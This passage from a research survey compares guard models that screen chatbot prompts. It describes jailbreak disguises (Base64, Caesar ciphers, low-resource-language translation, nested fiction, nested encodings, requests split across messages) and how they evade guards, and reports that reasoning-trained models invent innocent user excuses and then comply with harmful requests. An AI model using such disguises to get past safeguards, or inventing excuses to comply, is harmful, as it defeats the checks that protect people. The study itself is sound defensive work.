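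*Translate, then Detect* (Meta, 2025) compared translating text into English before classifying it with classifying the same text directly. It tested classifiers for toxic posts and comments, not guards for AI systems. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier separated toxic from harmless text better than the best direct classifier trained on data from other sources. Choosing the best of each after testing favours translation, because it had more combinations to choose from. But translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when both approaches used the same multilingual classifier. Where a direct classifier had trained on data from the same source as the test, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

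Translation helped more in languages with more text online and when the translations were better. This supports the prediction that writing out a request helps little in a language the guard can barely translate. It fits less well with the prediction that both approaches should do about equally well in widely used languages. But the classifiers were small, older models. A guard built on a recent multilingual model should already handle German or Spanish well, so it should gain less from translating.

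The study also found that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to translate toxic text. Fine-tuning it for translation solved this, but could reduce detection accuracy in low-resource languages. A guard built on a safety-trained chat model might also refuse halfway through a rationale that unwraps a harmful request, and so might a model that a developer asks to write rationales for training.

Judging directly works best if models represent harm similarly in every language, as the refusal directions described earlier suggested. *CREST* (2025) relies on this similarity. It grouped 100 languages into clusters and trained a label-only guard on 13 well-resourced languages, aiming to cover the rest. Earlier work, however, had often compared openly harmful requests with everyday instructions, which are easy to tell apart. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) found that when harmless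 prompts closely resembled harmful ones, the internal separation between the two weakened from high-resource languages to low-resource ones. A label-only guard is therefore likely to make many of its mistakes on dangerous-sounding but harmless questions in languages with little training text.

### The language of the rationale

In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a guard on about 30,000 English prompts and 6,000 in other languages. They gave each non-English prompt one rationale in English and another in its own language. During reinforcement learning, they added prompts with local slang and references, and rewarded the guard for reasoning about these in the prompt's language.

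The table shows F1 averaged over their five benchmarks. The first column of scores covers English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, which were all in MrGuard's training data, and the second covers languages that weren't in it.

| Guard | Writes a rationale | Languages in MrGuard's training | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard 8B | yes | 94.5 | 93.2 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | yes | 84.7 | 78.7 |
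| WildGuard 7B | no | 71.4 | 57.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | no | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 8B | no | 50.3 | 36.8 |

GuardReasoner was trained only on English, but it did better than the label-only guards in other languages. This could mean that rationales help safety training carry over to other languages, but the guards also differ in training data and, in WildGuard's case, base model. MrGuard and Aegis 2.0 share a base model and a source of English prompts, but MrGuard was also trained on prompts in other languages and with reinforcement learning, so the gap between them can't be due to rationales alone.

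These scores are also hard to compare with PolyGuard's. On non-English prompts from the benchmark XSafety, Llama Guard 3 scored about 26 in Kumar and colleagues' tests and 61 in Yang and colleagues'. The two groups must have selected or labelled the prompts differently.

A smaller experiment varied the language of the rationale and kept the base model fixed. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, by Al Sahili, describes this five-week project from early 2026 on a reasoning chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training data came from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies. The table gives the share of safe answers to harmful prompts on two benchmarks, averaged over English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

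| Safety training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | 0.570 |
| English prompts and rationales | 0.660 | 0.754 |
| Translated prompts, English rationales | 0.805 | 0.832 |
| Translated prompts and rationales | 0.826 | 0.842 |

In Al Sahili's results, most of the improvement came from translating the prompts. Translating the rationales as well added only 0.021 and 0.010, which could be ordinary variation between training runs, though Al Sahili concludes that it matters. The benchmarks don't show whether the model became more likely to refuse harmless questions.

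If the result holds for guard models, developers can keep rationales in English with little downside. That would suit unwrapping, because the recovered request would then be in English, the language with the most safety data.

### Stating the purpose behind role-play

When a request is framed as a story, the guard has to infer its purpose rather than decode its text. For "Write a scene in which a retired baker teaches her grandson to feed a sourdough starter", it can do this by stating what a full answer would contain.

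*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) had chat models identify the essential intention of a prompt before answering, with no extra training. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) trained models to do this. The researchers started with 100 disguised harmful prompts and their plain versions, and used a stronger model to write the reasoning that led from each disguised prompt to its plain version. They added 500 harmless prompts, each with a statement of what the user wanted. The statements never label a request harmful or harmless, because the researchers worried that a mistaken label would cause needless refusals.

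The table compares this with the earlier prompting method and with ordinary safety training, in which the model learns safe answers to undisguised harmful requests. It shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that received an answer with the maximum harm score of 10.

| Chat model and disguise | No defence | Prompted to find intent | Ordinary safety training | Trained to state intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
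| Llama 3.1 8B, nested fiction | 49 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewritten by a model | 88 | 32 | 98 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, nested fiction | 63 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rewritten by a model | 99 | 89 | 100 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, nested fiction | 86 | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, rewritten by a model | 98 | 60 | 96 | 40 |

Asking about intent was enough to defeat the nested fiction, which uses a fixed template. The rewritten prompts vary more, and training made a large difference on them. However, some failures fall below the strict threshold. After training, GPT-4.1-mini's answers to the rewritten prompts still averaged a harm score of 6.5.

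The table doesn't isolate the effect of stating intent, because ordinary safety training included no disguised prompts. Yeo and colleagues came closer in a further experiment, where they trained a Llama model that had not yet learned to follow instructions on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. One version learned to state intent, and the other apparently learned from the same samples without those statements. The version that stated intent gave far fewer harmful answers to rewritten prompts and refused fewer harmless questions. This is good evidence that stating intent helps a chat model, beyond the benefit of the extra examples.

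Models without this training were also given the written statements of intent, along with attack prompts that had previously worked on them. Attack success fell sharply for Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, but much less for Qwen. A correct statement of intent can therefore help a model that never learned to write one, but only if the model can judge the plain request well.

All the harmless training prompts were undisguised, so these models, like ARMOR, could have learned simply to distrust disguises.

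### A guard that states intent

*IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a separate guard. The guard reasons about the harmless and harmful purposes a prompt might have, then chooses one of four labels: completely unharmful, borderline unharmful, borderline harmful or completely harmful. The system rejects only completely harmful prompts. For borderline harmful prompts, the guard writes a safer version, which the chat model answers instead. Training used about 163,000 prompts with reasoning from DeepSeek-V3, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels and safe, useful rewrites.

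The 7B version of IntentionReasoner reached an F1 of 99.4 across six benchmarks, compared with 77.9 for GuardReasoner 8B, but the two guards were scored differently. For IntentionReasoner, a harmless prompt counted as a false alarm only if the guard called it completely harmful. If it labeled 30 of 100 harmless prompts borderline harmful and the rest unharmful, it would have no false alarms, while a guard with only two labels that called the same 30 harmful would have 30. Four of the six benchmarks also share sources with IntentionReasoner's training data.

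A test on the chat model's final answers is fairer. Shen and colleagues disguised 50 harmful requests in five ways and sent them to Qwen2.5-7B behind different guards. On average, 8.8% of the requests drew harmful answers with GuardReasoner 8B, 5.6% with WildGuard and 0.4% with IntentionReasoner 7B. On the hardest disguise, which embeds requests in other tasks, the rates were 40%, 22% and 2%. But the 3B version of IntentionReasoner allowed 24%, more than the 1.5B version's 14%, so results from 50 requests are noisy. Some of the benefit may also come from rewriting the prompts. The researchers did not train a version without the reasoning, so the contribution of stating intent is unknown.

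### Goal and framing as labels

A guard can also predict a prompt's purpose and disguise without writing a rationale. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of Rajesh Khanna Bolloju's October 2026 SecWest talk, describes a classifier that predicts whether a prompt is harmful, its underlying goal, and the framing that disguises the goal. For the sourdough prompt, these outputs could be "safe", "household instructions" and "fiction".

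If the training gives each output equal weight, the loss is

L = −log P(harm label | *x*) − log P(goal | *x*) − log P(framing | *x*).

With 16 equally common goals and eight equally common framings, the two extra labels carry log₂16 + log₂8 = 7 bits per example, compared with at most one bit for a safe-or-unsafe label. The classifier therefore has to learn more about each prompt than a label-only guard does, but it spends no time writing a rationale.

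However, the classifier can only choose from the goals on its list. It can label a prompt "household instructions" but can't state that it is about a sourdough starter, so its output doesn't show whether it interpreted the request correctly. The harm label also doesn't have to depend on the predicted goal. The classifier could predict both from the same internal features, and the two predictions could even contradict each other.

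Bolloju's team had almost no real attacks to learn from, so they generated harmful prompts for different combinations of goal and framing and used an automated judge to check the labels. Automated agents then look for prompts that the live classifier gets wrong. The team retrains the classifier on these mistakes, including legitimate prompts it blocked, and releases a new version only if recall holds and false positives stay within a set limit. That limit is useful for any guard, because retraining on missed attacks alone would push it towards flagging more prompts of every kind. SecWest gives no accuracy figures, so there is no evidence yet on whether the extra labels help with new framings.

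### Invented excuses

A model that reasons about a request's purpose may invent an innocent one. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) reports this in chat models that had been further trained on mathematics or code. Given a plainly harmful request, the models sometimes assumed that the user was a security professional or was writing fiction, though nothing in the prompt suggested it, and then complied.

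Before the reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards they gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of them, and between 20% and 60% of those answers came after at least one invented excuse. In more than 85% of the answers with an excuse, the model had also identified the request as harmful in its reasoning.

Yong and Bach then tested whether the excuses themselves had an effect. In 102 cases, they had the model replace the excuse with another sentence and measured its internal activity before and after. The excuses made the request appear less harmful to the model and increased its tendency to comply, while the replacement sentences changed neither measure much. Writing "the user is probably a novelist" could likewise lead a guard to misjudge a harmful request as safe.

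When Yong and Bach asked three of these models only to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe, which is somewhat reassuring for guards. A guard doesn't have to answer the request, so it should be less likely to produce a justification for complying. But all these prompts were harmful and undisguised, and a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Role-play is harder for guards because the prompt itself provides an innocent explanation.

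Adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data raised the refusal rate above 95%. About 37% of the safe outputs still contained an excuse, so the training mostly taught the model not to act on such excuses. Developers could also exclude unsupported claims from a guard's training rationales. For the question "What does a beehive need in winter?", a rationale should state that the user wants to know how to care for a hive, without assuming that the user is a beekeeper.

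### False alarms on fiction and research

A guard can also be too suspicious of stories and research. Yeo and colleagues found that intent training reduced refusals of harmless questions in Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, while ordinary safety training increased them. They used XSTest, which checks whether a model overreacts to a word in questions such as "How can I smash my exam next week", so the results don't show whether a model would accept a dark short story or a historian's question about a crime.

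Shen and colleagues report error rates for existing guards on their six benchmarks. WildGuard flagged 20.4% of the harmless prompts and missed 5.6% of the harmful ones. GuardReasoner 8B, the guard with rationales, flagged 18.4% and missed 6.6%, so it was barely better at avoiding false alarms. Many of the harmless prompts were designed to sound dangerous, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer errors.

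A useful test would include harmless and harmful versions of the same kind of scene. The difference is like that between a scene that mentions a baker feeding the starter and one that gives the quantities and timings. A guard that states what the answer would contain can make this distinction, and could allow a crime story that contains no working instructions.

Research requests often include a claim such as "I'm a food historian", and the guard needs a policy for claims it can't verify, including the claims of permission in Talos's logs. IntentionReasoner's rewriting is a compromise that lets the chat model write the scene or explain the history without the risky details, but it may remove something a genuine writer or researcher needs.

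### Requests split within and across messages

When all the parts of a request arrive in one message, the guard only has to reassemble and judge them. The closest test in these studies uses a single message with its text out of order. Without a guard, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to all 50 such prompts in Shen and colleagues' test. WildGuard, which only outputs a label, let through three, almost as few as the guards that reason (two for GuardReasoner 8B and none for IntentionReasoner 7B). WildGuard may have flagged the odd format without recovering the request, and the test had no harmless reordered prompts to rule this out.

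Requests split across messages pose a different problem. Suppose a user sends three messages:

1. Let X be "How do I desc".
2. Let Y be "ale a kettle?"
3. Answer X followed by Y.

A guard that receives only the third message can't detect that the question is about a kettle. If the same message ends 1,000 conversations, ten of them harmful, the guard receives identical input each time and can't tell them apart. Flagging the message every time would cause 990 false alarms, and passing it every time would miss all ten harmful requests. Writing a rationale doesn't help, because the guard still lacks the earlier messages.

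The guard therefore needs the earlier messages and training in combining them. Many guards lack one or both. Kumar and colleagues note that WildGuard's dataset contains only single exchanges and that two other guards, Aegis 1.0 and DuoGuard, process one piece of text at a time. PolyGuard takes one prompt and, optionally, one response. GuardReasoner's largest source of training data is WildGuard's dataset, so it was also trained mainly on single exchanges.

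Even when a guard model sees the full conversation, it can join split strings more easily than it can recognise a harmful task spread over several reasonable questions. As a harmless example, a user might ask what limescale is made of, which kitchen acids dissolve it and how long they take to work. The user never asks how to descale a kettle, but the answers together explain how. The guard has to infer the overall purpose and, as with role-play, may invent one or become too suspicious.

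Reading the whole conversation also takes more computation. If each of 20 messages has 100 tokens and the guard rereads everything after each one, it processes 21,000 tokens instead of 2,000. Software can avoid much of this by storing earlier results. Alternatively, the guard could keep a short summary of what the user has asked for and update it with each message. That would extend unwrapping to conversations, but an early mistake or omission could affect every later verdict.

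None of these studies reports separate results for requests split across messages. A proper test would use whole conversations, including harmless ones built from the same kinds of pieces. It would compare label-only guards with unwrapping guards and give both the full history. This test still wouldn't cover users who split a task across separate sessions, as some did in the logs Talos collected. To catch them, the operator would have to link each user's sessions and give the guard the combined history.

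## Decoding by software before a label-only guard

If programmers know the rule behind a disguise, ordinary software can undo it and pass the plain text to a guard trained only on labels. For such disguises, this guard resembles the version in the controlled experiment that receives the correct plain text. An unwrapping rationale is worth the delay only if it can do something the software can't.

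### DecipherGuard step by step

*DecipherGuard* places a decoding program in front of Llama Guard 3 8B. Its developers, from two Australian universities and the toll-road operator Transurban, designed it for company chatbots. The program checks for three disguises in a fixed order:

1. It tries to decode the prompt as Base64.
2. If that fails, a language detector checks whether the prompt is in Zulu. If it is, a translation service turns it into English.
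3. Otherwise, the program moves the letters through all 26 positions of the alphabet and uses the detector to find the version most like English.

Suppose a user sends "Mtb it N psny f xhfwk?" This isn't valid Base64, so the program reaches the third step unless the detector misclassifies it as Zulu. The table shows five of the 26 candidates.

| Places moved back | Candidate |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mtb it N psny f xhfwk? |
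| 1 | Lsa hs M ormx e wgevj? |
| 4 | Ipx ep J loju b tdbsg? |
| 5 | How do I knit a scarf? |
| 6 | Gnv cn H jmhs z rbzqe? |

Llama Guard then receives "How do I knit a scarf?" instead of the enciphered text. A prompt in plain English should pass through unchanged, because it looks most like English at position zero.

Very short texts can have two readings. Moving each letter of "cheer" seven places gives "jolly", so a program that receives only "jolly" can't determine which word the user meant. Whole sentences almost never have this problem. A Spanish prompt is harder to handle. It also reaches the third step, but no shift turns it into English, and the published algorithm has no branch for that case.

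The last component is an adapter, a set of about four million extra parameters. The developers trained it in 58 minutes and left Llama Guard's eight billion parameters unchanged. Every training prompt was a wrapped harmful request.

### How much the decoding contributed

The developers disguised 1,879 harmful requests in ten ways, which gave 18,790 wrapped prompts. The program decodes three of the disguises. Of the other seven, five use fixed templates, such as role-play, and two use code. For each disguise, the developers used 10% of the prompts for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They also tested the guard on 2,000 harmless prompts.

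The full system flagged 94.05% of the wrapped test prompts (its defence success rate), while Llama Guard, the best of the existing guards tested, flagged 57.65%. The rate rose from 2.55% to 98.74% for Base64, from 4.84% to 84.91% for the Caesar cipher and from 32.73% to 76.33% for Zulu. The full system wrongly flagged 1.12% of the harmless prompts, compared with 0.13% for Llama Guard.

| Version | Wrapped harmful prompts flagged |
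|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 57.65% |
| With the decoding program | 76.23% |
| With the adapter | 92.31% |
| With both | 94.05% |

Removing the adapter from the full system lowers the rate to 76.23%, while removing the decoding program lowers it by only 1.74 points. The paper's summary describes removing the adapter as a drop from 92.31% to 57.65%, but 92.31% is the rate for the adapter alone, not the full system, and 57.65% is the rate for plain Llama Guard.

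The averages also allow a rough estimate for the three encoded or translated disguises. If the decoding program had no effect on the other seven, Llama Guard flagged about 75% of the requests in these three after decoding, up from 13% before. It flagged 82% of the original requests in plain text, so decoding would have reversed most of the drop in detection that these disguises caused.

But the adapter did about as well without any decoding. It averaged 92.31% across all ten disguises, so it must have flagged at least 74% of the prompts in these three, even if it flagged every prompt in the other seven. It trained on fewer than 200 prompts in each disguise, so it probably learned to recognize Base64 and Caesar text rather than decode it. That was enough to score well because all the encoded prompts in training and testing were harmful.

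The 2,000 harmless prompts were all in plain English, so the false-alarm rate doesn't show how the guard treats a harmless question in Base64. Decoding first should help with such questions, since the guard then sees only the plain request. Testing this would require harmless encoded prompts, such as "Hello World" in Base64, which *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs with risky encoded ones.

All ten disguise methods appear in both training and testing, as do many of the underlying requests, so the result is also not evidence about new disguises. If the developers split each disguise's examples independently, about 61% of test requests also appeared in training under at least one other disguise (1 − 0.9⁹). The developers acknowledge that they never left a method out of training.

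*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that decoding alone helps. It placed a Base64 decoder before a small label-only classifier trained on plain text, so the classifier could not have learned to treat Base64 itself as suspicious. On 100 encoded harmful prompts, recall was 7% without the decoder and 100% with it. This test had no harmless encoded prompts either. The published rule for detecting Base64 accepts any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, so it matches ordinary words such as "knit". A usable decoder would need a stricter rule to avoid decoding ordinary English.

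### AdaptiveGuard and learning new disguises from examples

The system in *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) detects unusual prompts without decoding them and trains the guard to flag others like them. In an initial test, an existing guard, the 8B Llama Guard, flagged 72% of 100 harmful prompts in plain text, but only 50% in a template, 20% disguised as code and 12% in Base64.

AdaptiveGuard itself is a classifier built on GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. For each prompt *x*, the system takes the model's internal representation *f*(*x*) and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data:

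d_c(*x*) = √[(*f*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average for class *c*, safe or unsafe. Σ is the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to differences in directions where ordinary prompts vary widely. In the best setting, a prompt counts as unfamiliar if the smaller of its two distances is greater than that of 99% of the training prompts.

This method detected 95.5% of 1,050 wrapped prompts, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were wrapped. But Yang and colleagues had already used 17,176 other disguised prompts to train the guard to separate unusual inputs from ordinary ones. They had also limited the ordinary training prompts to fewer than 100 characters, so the detector may partly be measuring length.

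For each of ten disguises, they then updated the guard on about 50 detected prompts, one at a time, and tested it on 50 others. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, and Llama Guard after four when updated the same way. Base64 and Zulu took longer than the templates. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard's F1 on ordinary prompts was still about 85%, compared with 80% for Llama Guard 8B. The updates changed only a small adapter. When the researchers updated all of AdaptiveGuard's parameters instead, its F1 was 80%.

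A single guard updated on all ten disguises in turn flagged every test prompt. But each disguise was tested immediately after its own updates, so the result doesn't show whether the guard forgot earlier disguises as it learned new ones.

A guard can learn what a template looks like from two examples, but not how to interpret whatever request the template contains. All the update prompts were harmful, so the guard could learn to flag the disguise itself. In use, the detector might also select harmless prompts, such as a message in German or Base64 text pasted by a customer. A person or another model would have to label such prompts before each update, or the guard would learn to block them too.

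### Software compared with written unwrapping

A program that applies the decoding rule copies every letter correctly, including those in rare names and technical terms, which language models tend to replace with more common words. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran, 2026) shows that exact conversion helps guards that check the actions of AI agents. When the same actions appeared as shell commands instead of in a standard format, the share of harmless actions wrongly flagged rose by 21 to 47 percentage points for four of five specialised guards. A parser that restores the standard format before the guard reads the action removes the effect.

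Even if software decoded a request perfectly, the guard would still make the mistakes it makes on plain text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested WildGuard on 100 harmless requests matched by topic to harmful ones, and it flagged 45 of them even when they weren't encoded.

Software is also much faster than having the guard write even a one-sentence rationale, which it must do one token at a time. Ahmed and colleagues' preprocessing took less than 0.1 milliseconds per prompt. DecipherGuard's developers didn't measure its delay, which includes language detection and sometimes a call to a translation service.

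The main weakness of software decoding is unknown ciphers. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter that decodes seven common encodings and checks four versions of each input, including the original. Programmers can easily add an eighth encoding, but they must first know they need it. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, found that an output filter built to decode expected encodings failed on one that was not on its list. A program can try all 25 Caesar shifts, but a general substitution cipher has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so the program would have to solve it from letter patterns.

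A guard that writes rationales might recognise a cipher that the programmers overlooked. This is the strongest argument for training the guard to unwrap requests instead of decoding them with software, but it depends on what the base model can decode. Llama Guard 3's base model couldn't decode most of the encodings that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested. Software can decode any of them once a programmer has supplied the rule. The theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* limits both approaches, because it covers any efficient filter outside the chat model.

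Nested disguises require repeated decoding. If a user puts the enciphered scarf question into Base64, DecipherGuard's algorithm decodes the Base64 and stops, so Llama Guard receives "Mtb it N psny f xhfwk?" *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) proposes running every decoder repeatedly until the text stops changing, and checking the result at each level, but does not test this.

Decoding repeatedly may not be enough. If someone converts a sentence to Base64 and then shifts the letters, the result still looks like Base64 but decodes to nonsense. The program must undo the shift first, even though no shift produces English at that stage. It therefore has to try decoding in several orders, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each layer. A reasoning guard could choose a more promising order, but it would need practice with combined disguises and could make a mistake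 at any step.

AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* advises against trying to decode every input, because encodings can be nested, decoding uses computing power, and product codes and technical documents can trigger false alarms. By default, AWS lets encoded prompts through and checks the chat model's answer, while a separate filter blocks requests for encoded answers. Customers can also ban encoded text altogether. Checking the answer works for any input cipher as long as the answer is readable, but the system must generate at least part of the answer first.

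Role-play follows no rule that software could reverse. DecipherGuard relies on the adapter to handle its five template disguises. At its default threshold, Ahmed and colleagues' classifier caught none of 60 harmful prompts that had been broken up and placed in an innocent-looking structure. They report that a much lower threshold caught all 60 with no false alarms. That is hard to reconcile with its 95.2% precision at the default threshold, which already implies some false alarms. A rationale that states what the answer would give the user has a clearer advantage against these disguises than against Base64.

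### A reasoning guard with decoding tools

The two approaches can be combined. A reasoning guard could identify the likely disguise, call a program to decode it, and judge the decoded text. For the scarf question, the guard would identify a Caesar cipher, run the program to get all the shifts, quote the readable one in its rationale, and state that the user wants help with knitting. It wouldn't have to convert letters itself, but it would still need training to choose the right tool and detect a bad result. For requests disguised as stories, it would reason without a tool.

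No published test seems to cover a guard trained to call decoding tools. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents that builds and reuses its own checking tools, though not for decoding. One of its prompts asks a model to simulate running a tool and report the result. A decoder would have to run as real software, because a model simulating one could make up the decoded text, just as it could when writing a rationale.

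Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Blind, Not Weak*. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a chat model that reads images, copy out any text in an image and restate the request in a sentence or two. An existing guard then judged the restatement. In a further version, the guard also judged the text before decoding, and the system blocked the request if the guard flagged either one.

The researchers disguised 100 harmful requests in 11 ways, five using text and six using images. They counted a request as successful if any of its 11 versions drew a harmful answer. They also measured refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, including refusals by the chat model itself. The table gives percentages.

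| Guard | Reasoning guard | Attack success: guard alone | With decoding | Both texts checked | Harmless refused: guard alone | With decoding | Both texts checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | no | 77 | 68 | 43 | 48.2 | 62.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | no | 75 | 68 | 50 | 49.3 | 62.0 | 83.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | no | 66 | 78 | 49 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | yes | 84 | 71 | 63 | 65.2 | 59.2 | 84.7 |
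| ThinkGuard | yes | 79 | 81 | 58 | 44.3 | 47.2 | 61.8 |

Without a guard, 89% of the harmful requests succeeded and the chat model refused 25.8% of the harmless ones. Decoding alone had mixed effects on attack success, none significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Checking both the original and the decoded text lowered attack success for every guard, but usually led to many more refusals of harmless requests. The two reasoning guards did no better than the other three, though all five were trained differently and none was trained with the decoder.

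Llama Guard 3 did worse on decoded requests, mainly because decoding lost information. The guard blocked 94% of harmful requests disguised as code, but only 21% after the model had restated them in prose. An unwrapping rationale that paraphrases the request too early could lose information in the same way.

A separate comparison using the six image disguises suggests that restating requests mostly made WildGuard block fewer of them, whether harmful or harmless. Given an exact copy of the text, WildGuard blocked 92% of harmful requests and 69% of harmless ones, a gap of 23 points. Given the decoded restatement, it blocked about 69% and 48%, a gap of 21 points, so it separated harmful from harmless requests about equally well in both cases.

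The full process took 1.9 times as long as using a guard alone. Exact decoding software could reduce that time for Base64 and similar encodings, and would avoid losing detail in a model's summary. But this experiment used a model to decode every disguise, so it doesn't measure how much a reasoning guard would gain from exact tools.
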